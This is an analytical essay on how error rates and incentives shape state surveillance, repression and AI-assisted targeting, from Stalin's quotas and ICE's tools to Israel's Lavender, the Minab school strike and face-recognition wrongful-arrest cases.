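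*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* presents a model in which weak penalties for wrongful arrest lead to worse investigations and therefore more crime. In the model, if officers are hardly accountable, making them more accountable reduces both crime and false convictions. Beyond some point, stronger penalties still protect innocent people but allow more crime.

### Selective and indiscriminate violence

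Armies fighting rebels face the same problem, but their punishments are far worse. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, aimed at people who helped the enemy, from indiscriminate violence, which hits people regardless of what they did. If soldiers burn a whole village because rebels slept there, a villager who refused to help the rebels loses his house anyway, so obeying the army no longer protects him and joining the rebels might. Kalyvas argues that armies use indiscriminate violence largely because they don't know who the rebels are, and that it tends to backfire unless the rebels are too weak to protect anyone.

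Not all the evidence supports that conclusion. Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005, often more or less at random, with similar villages that it didn't shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Indiscriminate violence may therefore succeed, so its victims can't count on a government giving it up.

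If governments use indiscriminate violence because they lack information, better surveillance should make their violence more selective. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) argues that this happened in Syria. The government could spy on people's messages where it left the internet on. Cutting it off made it harder for the opposition to organize, but also deprived the government of information about whom to target.

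Gohdes gave preliminary figures in a 2014 talk, *Information Control & State Repression*. Researchers had documented 191,369 killings between March 2011 and April 2014. She used machine learning to help sort about 60,000 records into targeted killings, described with words such as "executed" or "hands tied", and untargeted ones, described with words such as "shelling". She also estimated the number of unrecorded deaths. About one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

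These figures are shares, so they don't show whether surveillance saved lives overall. They also don't show that the government killed the people it meant to kill, because a mistaken arrest and execution still counts as a targeted killing. And the government may have cut off the internet in places it was already planning to bomb. Still, the result fits Kalyvas's argument and suggests that better information puts opponents in more danger, even if it spares some of their neighbours.

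### When lawful conduct raises the risk of a mistake

Wrong identifications can help a government that wants to discourage lawful conduct. Suppose agents scan faces at a protest, and some of the scans produce false matches. People can avoid that risk by staying home. Let q₀ be the chance of wrongful punishment for someone who stays home, q₁ the chance for someone who attends, and S the severity of the punishment. Attending then raises a person's expected wrongful punishment by (q₁ − q₀)S, in addition to requiring time and bus fare.

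Even a small error rate can deter people from protesting when the punishment is severe. If attending a protest adds a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly punished, a foreign student who risks deportation, and would pay $200,000 to avoid it, faces the equivalent of a $200 entrance fee. For a citizen who risks only a night in a cell, and would pay $2,000 to avoid it, the equivalent fee is $2.

Only errors linked to the protest discourage people from attending. If a database wrongly flags citizens as noncitizens at random, they gain nothing by staying home. A more accurate tool would help the student only if the government left lawful protesters alone. If it deports foreigners for protesting, she has to fear being correctly identified.

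An incident in Portland, Maine shows how the risk can spread to other people. Techdirt's Tim Cushing recounts an NPR report that Xenia Pantos stopped a car to watch immigration agents at work. A man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security then phoned Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, and asked whether anyone else drove her vehicle. He told her that people who did "that type of thing" were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. ICE denies using its tools to target protesters. If the caller was telling the truth, people who lend their cars to others could come to the agents' attention themselves.

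In the best-known study of the chilling effect, published in 2016, Jonathon Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Visits fell by about 20 percent, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Very few of these readers can have been terrorists, so if surveillance kept them away, they were probably afraid of being mistaken for terrorists. But Penney couldn't ask them, and some may just have lost interest in the subject.

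PEN America, a writers' organization, surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance, and 28 percent said they had cut back on or avoided social media. However, people who worry about surveillance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey relies on writers' own accounts of why they kept quiet.

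Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment with 255 people gives better evidence of cause. She reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online, then asked everyone how willing they were to comment on a post about American airstrikes. The reminder made people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified.

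None of these studies tested face scans or varied the error rate, so they can't show how much of the chilling effect would remain if the tools never made mistakes. Surveillance also doesn't always keep people at home. Organizers estimated that nearly 7 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration in October 2025, months after the government had begun detaining foreign students for their political views. Most of the protesters were presumably citizens, who risked less than the students did.

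### Stalin's quotas

A dictator may accept errors without wanting them. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) models a ruler who knows roughly how many enemies he has but not who they are. He loses power if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. He can hold elections, or he can kill and imprison people whom his secret police label as enemies until the share is low enough.

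Let α be the share of citizens who are enemies, θ the largest share he can survive, and ρ the chance that the police label any given person correctly. The precision of the labels, the share of labelled people who really are enemies, is:

π = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

If he removes a share m of the population, all of them labelled as enemies, he gets rid of πm real ones. The enemies who remain, α − πm, must be no more than θ(1 − m), because the population has shrunk too. So the smallest purge that keeps him in power is:

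m = (α − θ) / (π − θ)

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 citizens are enemies and he can survive 80 per 1,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly innocent victims multiply as information gets worse:

| Labels that are correct | Labelled people who are enemies | Killed or imprisoned per 1,000 citizens | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 24 | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 48 | 24 |
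| 80% | 31% | 88 | 61 |
| 60% | 14% | 318 | 273 |

A ruler who cares only about power will go ahead with repression even when he knows that most of his victims are innocent. If he has already decided on repression, better information saves lives. But he loses something with each victim, such as a worker, so better information also makes repression more attractive relative to elections. Suppose he would rather hold elections than remove more than 60 people per 1,000. If his police label 80 percent of people correctly, he would need to remove 88, so he holds elections and nobody dies. If they label 90 percent correctly, he removes 48, including 24 innocent people who would have been safe under the less accurate labels. This is the clearest argument that errors can limit abuse, and it depends on the ruler having an acceptable alternative to repression.

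Gregory and colleagues compared the model with Soviet archives on three of Stalin's campaigns. In 1930 Stalin set a quota of 60,000 executions and camp sentences for kulaks, the better-off peasants, and the secret police reached about 65,000. In July 1937 the secret police received quotas of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences for a vague list of enemies, including former kulaks and "anti-Soviet elements". Regional offices asked for more, and the total reached 767,397. A third campaign, against Poles, Germans and other national minorities, had no quotas and had 343,731 victims in 1937 and 1938.

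The regime was less concerned about mistakes in the second campaign than in the first. In 1930 the Politburo complained that officials were wrongly treating middle peasants as kulaks, and the police checked tax documents when victims appealed. In 1937 Stalin told citizens to report suspected enemies even if they were right only 5 percent of the time. Relatives sent the prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that the people arrested were innocent, but nobody set up a commission to examine them. About a third of the people arrested in 1930 were imprisoned or put to death, compared with 85 percent in 1937.

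The police had more information in 1937, including reports from some 500,000 informants, but Gregory and colleagues argue that the information was worse. Officials could recognize kulaks by their land and livestock, but hidden enemies had no visible marks, and interrogators tortured prisoners until they named friends and acquaintances. A larger database wouldn't have fixed this, because nobody had defined what the police were looking for.

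The history fits the model, but three campaigns are too few to test it. Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which under the model should have meant fewer victims. Gregory and colleagues answer that he also saw more enemies and had worse information, which outweighed his security. Nobody can measure any of these three quantities directly, so the model could fit almost any result. Gregory and colleagues say they have shown only that the facts are consistent with it.

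They also rate the information used against national minorities as extremely good, since Soviet passports recorded nationality. But they report in a footnote that police in the Perm region arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, of whom only 390 were German. Even when a man was correctly labeled German, that wasn't evidence that he was a spy.

Stalin's campaigns don't support the idea that errors are useful for frightening people. He kept them as secret as he could, and officials told families that executed relatives had gone to prison. He seems to have considered it acceptable for innocent people to die as long as enemies were removed.

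### Whether ICE cares if its information is good

Soviet police chiefs had reason to ignore mistakes, because an officer who freed someone later "proven" to be an enemy could be arrested himself. ICE agents face no such threat, but Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says pressure for numbers has made the agency indifferent to accuracy. "They don't care if the information they have is good," she says in *ICE's Use of AI Will Lead to Big Mistakes. Maybe That's the Point*, in a passage that forum user spit_evil_olive_tips reposted. She thinks the government wants more arrests and deportations than it can carry out legally.

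ICE is under pressure to make many arrests and deportations. IBTimes UK's *Why ICE's Shift to AI-Driven Deportation Raises Concerns?* cites a goal of a million deportations a year, or about 2,700 a day. In May 2025, Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, called for at least 3,000 arrests a day, though government lawyers later told a court that ICE had no such quota. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that ICE pays contractors bonuses for finding immigrants, and that two in three people it arrests on the street have no criminal record. The arrest figure suggests ICE is less selective about whom it arrests, but doesn't show that it arrests the wrong people, since people without a criminal record can be deportable.

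How much a mistaken arrest hurts ICE depends on whether its superiors count arrests or lawful deportations, since arresting a citizen raises only the number of arrests. In October 2025 ProPublica reported that immigration agents had held more than 170 US citizens, over 50 of them after questioning their citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security answered that its operations were highly targeted and did not lead to arrests of citizens for immigration enforcement. ICE does release citizens, which it wouldn't do if detaining them served its purposes as well as detaining anyone else. But some were held for more than a day first, and ProPublica's count doesn't show how many of the stops involved software.

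An ICE official's testimony also suggests that agents care about accuracy when choosing where to go. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which defends journalists, quotes him on how agents use ELITE, the map of possible targets. If the map shows one person at a house with about a 10 percent likelihood of living there, he said, "you're not going to go there". Agents prefer places where the map shows many people.

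That preference makes accuracy less important to them. Let r be the chance that the person sought is at the address, and s the chance that, if he isn't, agents find somebody else they can detain. The chance that the visit leads to at least one detention is r + (1 − r)s. At an isolated house where s is zero, improving r from 50 to 90 percent raises the chance of a detention from 50 to 90 percent. In a crowded building where s is 80 percent, the same improvement raises it only from 90 to 98 percent. These values are assumed, but they show how an agency could have much less need for accurate addresses where agents are likely to find someone else to detain.

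ICE has also corrected errors that hurt the agency itself. According to Futurism, ICE began reviewing its duty rosters to call the mislabelled recruits back for training. Errors that hurt other people seem to get a slower response. According to Lawfare, records released under freedom of information law show that the immigration service, a separate agency in the same department, expanded an AI tool nationally before anyone had approved the legally required privacy assessment. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

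The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) generally answers that a person reviews the software's output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy and criticizes the department for using it to avoid classifying its tools as high-risk. The experiments on automation bias partly support her, since reviewers accept many false matches but also reject many.

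Galperin's claim is therefore too broad. ICE appears to care about errors that waste its agents' time or leave it with untrained officers. It has shown much less concern about errors that harm the person detained, which are the errors she warns about. Such an agency would still buy better software, because more accurate addresses save time, but it would have little reason to pay for checks that protect only the people it might detain.

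### Warnings that repeat the sales pitch

Critics of surveillance sometimes describe tools as more powerful than anyone has shown them to be. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype". He argued that critics repeat a company's claims about what its product can do and only change the tone from excitement to alarm. This gives the company free advertising and draws attention away from duller problems, such as a product that doesn't work.

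*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji and colleagues, makes a similar case with examples. It sorts failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear only after deployment, and false claims about what a product can do. If software can't read criminal intent from a face, debating the ethics of doing so helps the seller by assuming that the product works.

Government surveillance offers some support for both views. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* reports that ICE and Customs and Border Protection deployed their face search app knowing it couldn't do what the Department of Homeland Security said it could. Froude quotes the department as saying the app can "determine or verify" a person's identity. The criminologist Ian Adams told Inkstick that police departments are in an "unregulated buying frenzy" for AI products that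 mostly fail at even their simplest goal. For example, companies sold report-writing software as a way to save time, but studies found that officers wrote no faster with it.

Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate. Galperin says AI companies with large debts and too few paying customers see the government as a way out. Officials can exaggerate too. When 404 Media reported ICE's claims about its list of 20 million people, the reporter warned readers to take the officials' comments with "a pinch of salt".

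Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. If an agent tells someone filming him, as a bluff, that they will be added to a database, critics who repeat the claim as fact help frighten other people out of filming. Accurate warnings have the same effect, but people need them to judge the risk of filming.

The reply to Vinsel is that some of these tools work, as the laboratory test of Idemia's program and the record of London's live cameras show. Critics who fear those cameras are relying on measurements. No measurements have been published for the language models that sort tips or extract addresses for ICE, so Raji and colleagues' demand for proof is stronger for those models.

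Critics can also warn about a system before it works. The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls ICE's growing collection of data "repression as a service" but says that the administration has built only part of it and may never fully automate it. The data still matter because a government that has combined its databases can add better software later.

Finally, a tool can increase an agency's power without being accurate. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026), about a hearing that two members of Congress held in July, makes an argument that doesn't depend on the technology always identifying the right person. A false match can give an agent an excuse to detain someone he already wanted to detain. A sceptic who claims that a tool is harmless has to show that nobody acts on its results, which is harder than showing that they are often wrong.

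### Fewer errors per search, more searches

Better software can wrongly identify more people if agencies use it more. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 searches a year, each search returns one name, and 1 percent of the names are wrong. The agency then buys software that makes a fifth as many errors per search and runs ten times as many searches:

| | Searches | Names that are wrong | Wrong identifications | Correct identifications |
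|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| New software | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 998,000 |

Wrong identifications double because searches grew tenfold while the error rate fell only fivefold. They would have fallen if searches had grown less than fivefold. Correct identifications rise about tenfold, and any abuse of them may rise too. If the agency misuses 1 percent of its correct results, for example to punish lawful protesters, it harms 9,980 people this way instead of 990. At that rate, misuse harms about as many people as errors do under the old software, and about five times as many under the new software.

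But most of the extra correct results might help find people wanted for serious crimes. Someone whose face the agency would have searched anyway is also better off with the new software.

It is harder to establish whether better accuracy leads to wider use. The best evidence that it can comes from South Wales Police, which stopped using live face recognition after it lost a court case in 2020, partly because it hadn't properly checked the software for bias. The force announced in 2023 that it would resume, after the National Physical Laboratory removed that obstacle by finding no statistically significant bias at the settings the force used. Police in London have also cited the low number of false alerts to defend the cameras while expanding their use.

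But use can also grow without better software. British police searched the national police database an average of roughly 75,000 times a year between 2018 and 2024, and about 300,000 times a year by late 2025, before they had replaced their outdated program. The police chiefs' decision to drop the stricter threshold suggests that demand for leads drove use more than accuracy did.

ICE would probably have bought more surveillance tools even if none had improved, because it faces demand for more deportations and has the money. Besides its 2025 budget, the agency has at least another $56.25 billion to spend over three years, according to Techdirt. Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, argues that automated immigration enforcement also avoids the institutions that would normally hold it to account. If so, ICE could carry on despite an accuracy problem that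 might have stopped South Wales Police for years.

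## The same dispute over military targeting

Armies use similar software to decide whom and what to bomb. A man killed in a mistaken strike has no chance to correct the error, as a wrongly arrested man might eventually do by showing the police his timesheets.

### Lavender

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the program used surveillance data, such as whether someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

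At its peak, the list had about 37,000 people on it. Its length depended on the threshold the army chose, just as the threshold in a face search determines how many candidates it returns. One officer said that when the army defined militants more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

Intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen people from the list by hand and concluded that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, hence the reported error rate of 10 percent. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use the list. An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean 3,700 people were wrongly included. Chance adds little uncertainty, since a random sample of 300 would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 percent. The staff's definition of an error matters more, because Hamas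 also governed Gaza, and someone affiliated with it isn't necessarily a fighter.

Some of the errors resembled those a language model can make when it merges different people's police records. Lavender listed people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that a militant had once owned.

One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was male. He could catch a woman listed by mistake this way, but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. This goes beyond automation bias, because by these accounts the army didn't require officers to look at any other evidence.

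The army denies the officers' account. Its spokesperson said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. If that is true, 10 percent is the error rate of a list of leads, and the share of strikes that hit the wrong person could be much lower. The disagreement remains unsettled because the officers spoke anonymously and outsiders can't examine the sample.

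A target list that is wrong 10 percent of the time is far more accurate than Detroit's police chief believed his face search software to be, but it is also far more dangerous if the next step is a bomb instead of a detective's check. Commanders who know the error rate can set a stricter threshold, demand independent evidence for each name, or accept the errors. If the officers' accounts are right, Israeli commanders chose to accept the errors.

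### When the list is right

A strike on a correctly identified militant can still be unlawful. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Nordot, the investigation's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level Hamas member, and as many as 100 for a commander. The Conversation describes a companion program called Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerted the army when a man on the list came home, often to his family. More accurate alerts would have made his family more likely to die with him.

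Suppose the army bombs 100 people from the list, ten of them listed by mistake, and each strike kills 15 bystanders. The ten mistaken strikes kill 160 civilians: the ten targets and 150 bystanders. The 90 strikes on real militants kill 1,350 bystanders. A perfect list would prevent about a tenth of the civilian deaths. Even if each strike killed only one bystander, 90 of the 110 civilian deaths would occur in strikes on real militants.

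These totals are invented, and the reported allowances were limits, not averages. The army could also argue that killing a militant justified some of the 1,350 deaths, while nothing was gained from the other 160. But with a permissive limit on civilian deaths, an army can do much more damage with correct names than with wrong ones.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

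The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, which had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

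The building had been a school for years. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that by 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and that recent satellite images showed play areas and sports fields. Air Force Times reported that the school had its own website. The missiles apparently hit what the officers had aimed at. The mistake was in the record, as when an immigration agent's app finds the right person but shows an old legal status.

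An analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but the analyst's note was in a system that didn't communicate with the target database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders also bypassed more general alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

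It is less clear how much AI contributed. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarize documents. But his sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the targets, and said the base was probably on a list the military had built over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search would have turned up the school.

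Later reporting gave AI a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarizes a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the inquiry described old intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The two accounts are compatible, since people may have made the original mistake and software may have moved it towards a strike too quickly for anyone to catch it.

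None of this shows that a model chose the school or mistook it for a base. The Decoder says Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but doesn't say the school was one of them. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, says a chatbot like Claude apparently wasn't decisive in selecting the target, and that Maven reportedly adopted the outdated classification.

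Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

The official findings might settle the matter, but the Pentagon still hadn't released them on 26 November. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. In July, President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were holding the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

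Whether the strike broke the law of war also depends on details that remain secret. An honest mistake isn't automatically a violation, but an attacker must take all feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows the attacker failed to do so. The bypassed warnings would strengthen that argument, because commanders who knew their data might be years old had reason to recheck the target.

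### Speed

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one in every 1,000 target records was as badly out of date as the one for Minab, there would have been 13 such strikes that month. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

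Supporters of military AI expect it to spare civilians by providing better information. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) looked for this effect in early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence of it. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced the technology. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since a change in the number or type of strikes could have the same effect.

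Former officials told O'Connor that the systems used in Iran largely did what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that the systems generate as many valuable targets as possible and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Maven could produce targets quickly without achieving what the Pentagon wanted.

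### Anthropic's two refusals

Two days before the Minab strike, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request for permission to make "any lawful use" of Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic's reasons match the two objections to surveillance tools.

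Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons is that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that they would put American troops and civilians at risk. A 2021 experiment with older software shows how such systems can fail. The target-recognition program was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Amodei adds that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. But he doesn't object to them in principle. He says they "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

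Amodei objects to mass surveillance because he expects it to work. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but he warns that powerful AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He calls this "incompatible with democratic values" and doesn't mention the risk that the picture might be wrong.

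The Pentagon answered that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune (2026). The article noted that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". For example, if the Pentagon doesn't count buying location records as surveillance, its assurance doesn't cover the practice that worries Amodei. Anthropic also said the contract language it received would have let the government disregard the safeguards at will.

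The government also has a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army may not want to depend on a supplier that can forbid lawful uses. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, but says Anthropic won't provide its AI for these two uses.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Amodei says the government had never before done to an American company. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability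 to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

If models became reliable enough, Anthropic would lose its main reason for refusing autonomous weapons, and proper oversight would resolve the rest of its objection. It would still refuse mass surveillance, because a more capable model would assemble a more complete picture of each person. That refusal would become unnecessary only if the law forbade the surveillance, since "any lawful use" would then no longer include it.

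Other critics could object even to a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and some may refuse. A weapon that always hit its assigned target would remove that obstacle, much as cheap tracking removed the need for a team of agents. Amodei comes close to this objection when he praises the judgment of professional troops, but he treats that judgment as something better guardrails might replace.

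His refusal also covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. It wouldn't apply to a system like Lavender, where the officers said someone spent 20 seconds approving each target, or to the strike on Minab, which senior commanders approved.

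## Which safeguards address which harm

More reliable software would resolve Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons but not its objection to mass surveillance. Similarly, most safeguards for police and immigration tools address either errors or the power the tools give the government. A few address both, and some that reduce errors make abuse easier.

### Better software, thresholds and scores

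Replacing a poor algorithm is probably the easiest way to reduce wrong identifications, because officers don't have to change how they work. In the British laboratory tests, Idemia's program separated every correct match from every stranger, which the older Cognitec program could not do. Police forces can require accurate software when they buy it. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities limits forces to software that meets a minimum accuracy standard for every demographic group in NIST's tests, but it doesn't specify the minimum. Better software doesn't protect peaceful protesters, because it will identify them more reliably.

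A higher threshold also reduces false matches but does little to protect the people a government is actually looking for. At 0.9, Cognitec's program made no false matches but still found 92 percent of the people who were in the gallery, so a government looking for 100 protesters in its gallery would miss only about eight. Thresholds are also easy to lower again, as British police chiefs did a month after raising theirs.

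A similarity score helps officers who know what it means, but the 93 percent in Robert Dillon's case made a wrong lead look strong. Detroit's police must now include more useful information in their report on each lead: any defects in the probe image, the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds five photographs of a man and only the oldest one matched, an investigator has a reason for doubt that a score alone would not show.

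### The Osorio case

Corroboration should catch the errors that remain, and many police forces already require it. A case from Florence, Kentucky, shows how little the requirement can achieve. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank there on 30 August 2024, using an apparently fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software.

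The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a man with a different name. At least one result was wrong unless both belonged to the same person. Kilmer chose Osorio for reasons not given in the lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and Kilmer did nothing further to confirm the match.

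Under Florence's policy, a match was only a lead and couldn't establish probable cause. Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant anyway. He wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and didn't mention the face search. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, according to Uniting Now, although ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024. Florida sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for forgery. He spent about two weeks in jail before his release on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska.

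Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and in November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that no such right was clearly established, and he denies wrongdoing.

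Kilmer could still win, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, since it comes from a district court, and it concerns an arrest with no corroboration. In more than half of the known American cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs, which police could present as corroboration. Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit over such an arrest. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found her lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause.

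### Why the written policy failed

Florence's rule depended on the detective choosing to follow it. The only outsider who could have stopped the arrest beforehand was the judge who issued the warrant, and that judge didn't know about the face search. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe the judge would have refused the warrant if given a full account.

The Kentucky League of Cities' model policy has similar weaknesses. It dates from May 2025, after Osorio's arrest, and isn't Florence's own policy. It requires a second examiner to repeat the comparison, but that examiner looks at the same two faces. It accepts an eyewitness identification as corroboration, although that may not be independent of the search. Under the policy, a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges and creates no higher duty of care in civil claims, so enforcement depends largely on the officer's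 own department.

Officers elsewhere have known the rule and ignored it. In Reno, Nevada, Officer Jager arrested a man named Killinger after a false match. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

In Cleveland, a detective investigating a murder searched for a suspect's face and got photographs of several people. According to a defence lawyers' brief described in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), he had been warned that the result was only a lead, but he told the judge in his warrant application that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where agencies share intelligence. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief* reports that the trial judge suppressed the evidence police found in the home of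 the defendant, Tolbert, and prosecutors appealed. If Tolbert committed the murder, the detective's omission could let a correctly identified killer go free, so police also have a reason to want honest warrant applications.

### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit has had a lead-only policy since 2019, but its police still arrested Woodruff in 2023. The June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams added rules that other people can check. Its terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

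Police must have reliable evidence beyond a face match and a lineup, such as phone records or DNA, before they arrest anyone or ask for an arrest warrant. They also need independent evidence before holding a lineup, and the photograph they show can't come from the face search. Only someone who saw the crime can be a witness. The officer running the lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that software produced the lead.

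Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead before an investigator receives it. In the DHS-sponsored study, volunteers accepted 21 percent of the false matches that involved the closest lookalikes. If each reviewer did the same and judged independently, fewer than one false match in 100 would pass all three. But the reviewers look at the same resemblance and may know what their colleagues decided, so the real figure is surely higher.

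The report on the lead must accompany any request for a warrant. It warns that the match is not a positive identification, and that every result is false when the suspect has no photograph in the database. A judge in Detroit would therefore learn these facts, unlike the judge in Osorio's case. If prosecutors bring charges, the police must also give them the report.

The rules also limit police power. Police may search only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and the most serious home invasions. They may not use live video or phones, check anyone's immigration status, or search for people solely because of their political activity. Breaking the policy is grounds for dismissal.

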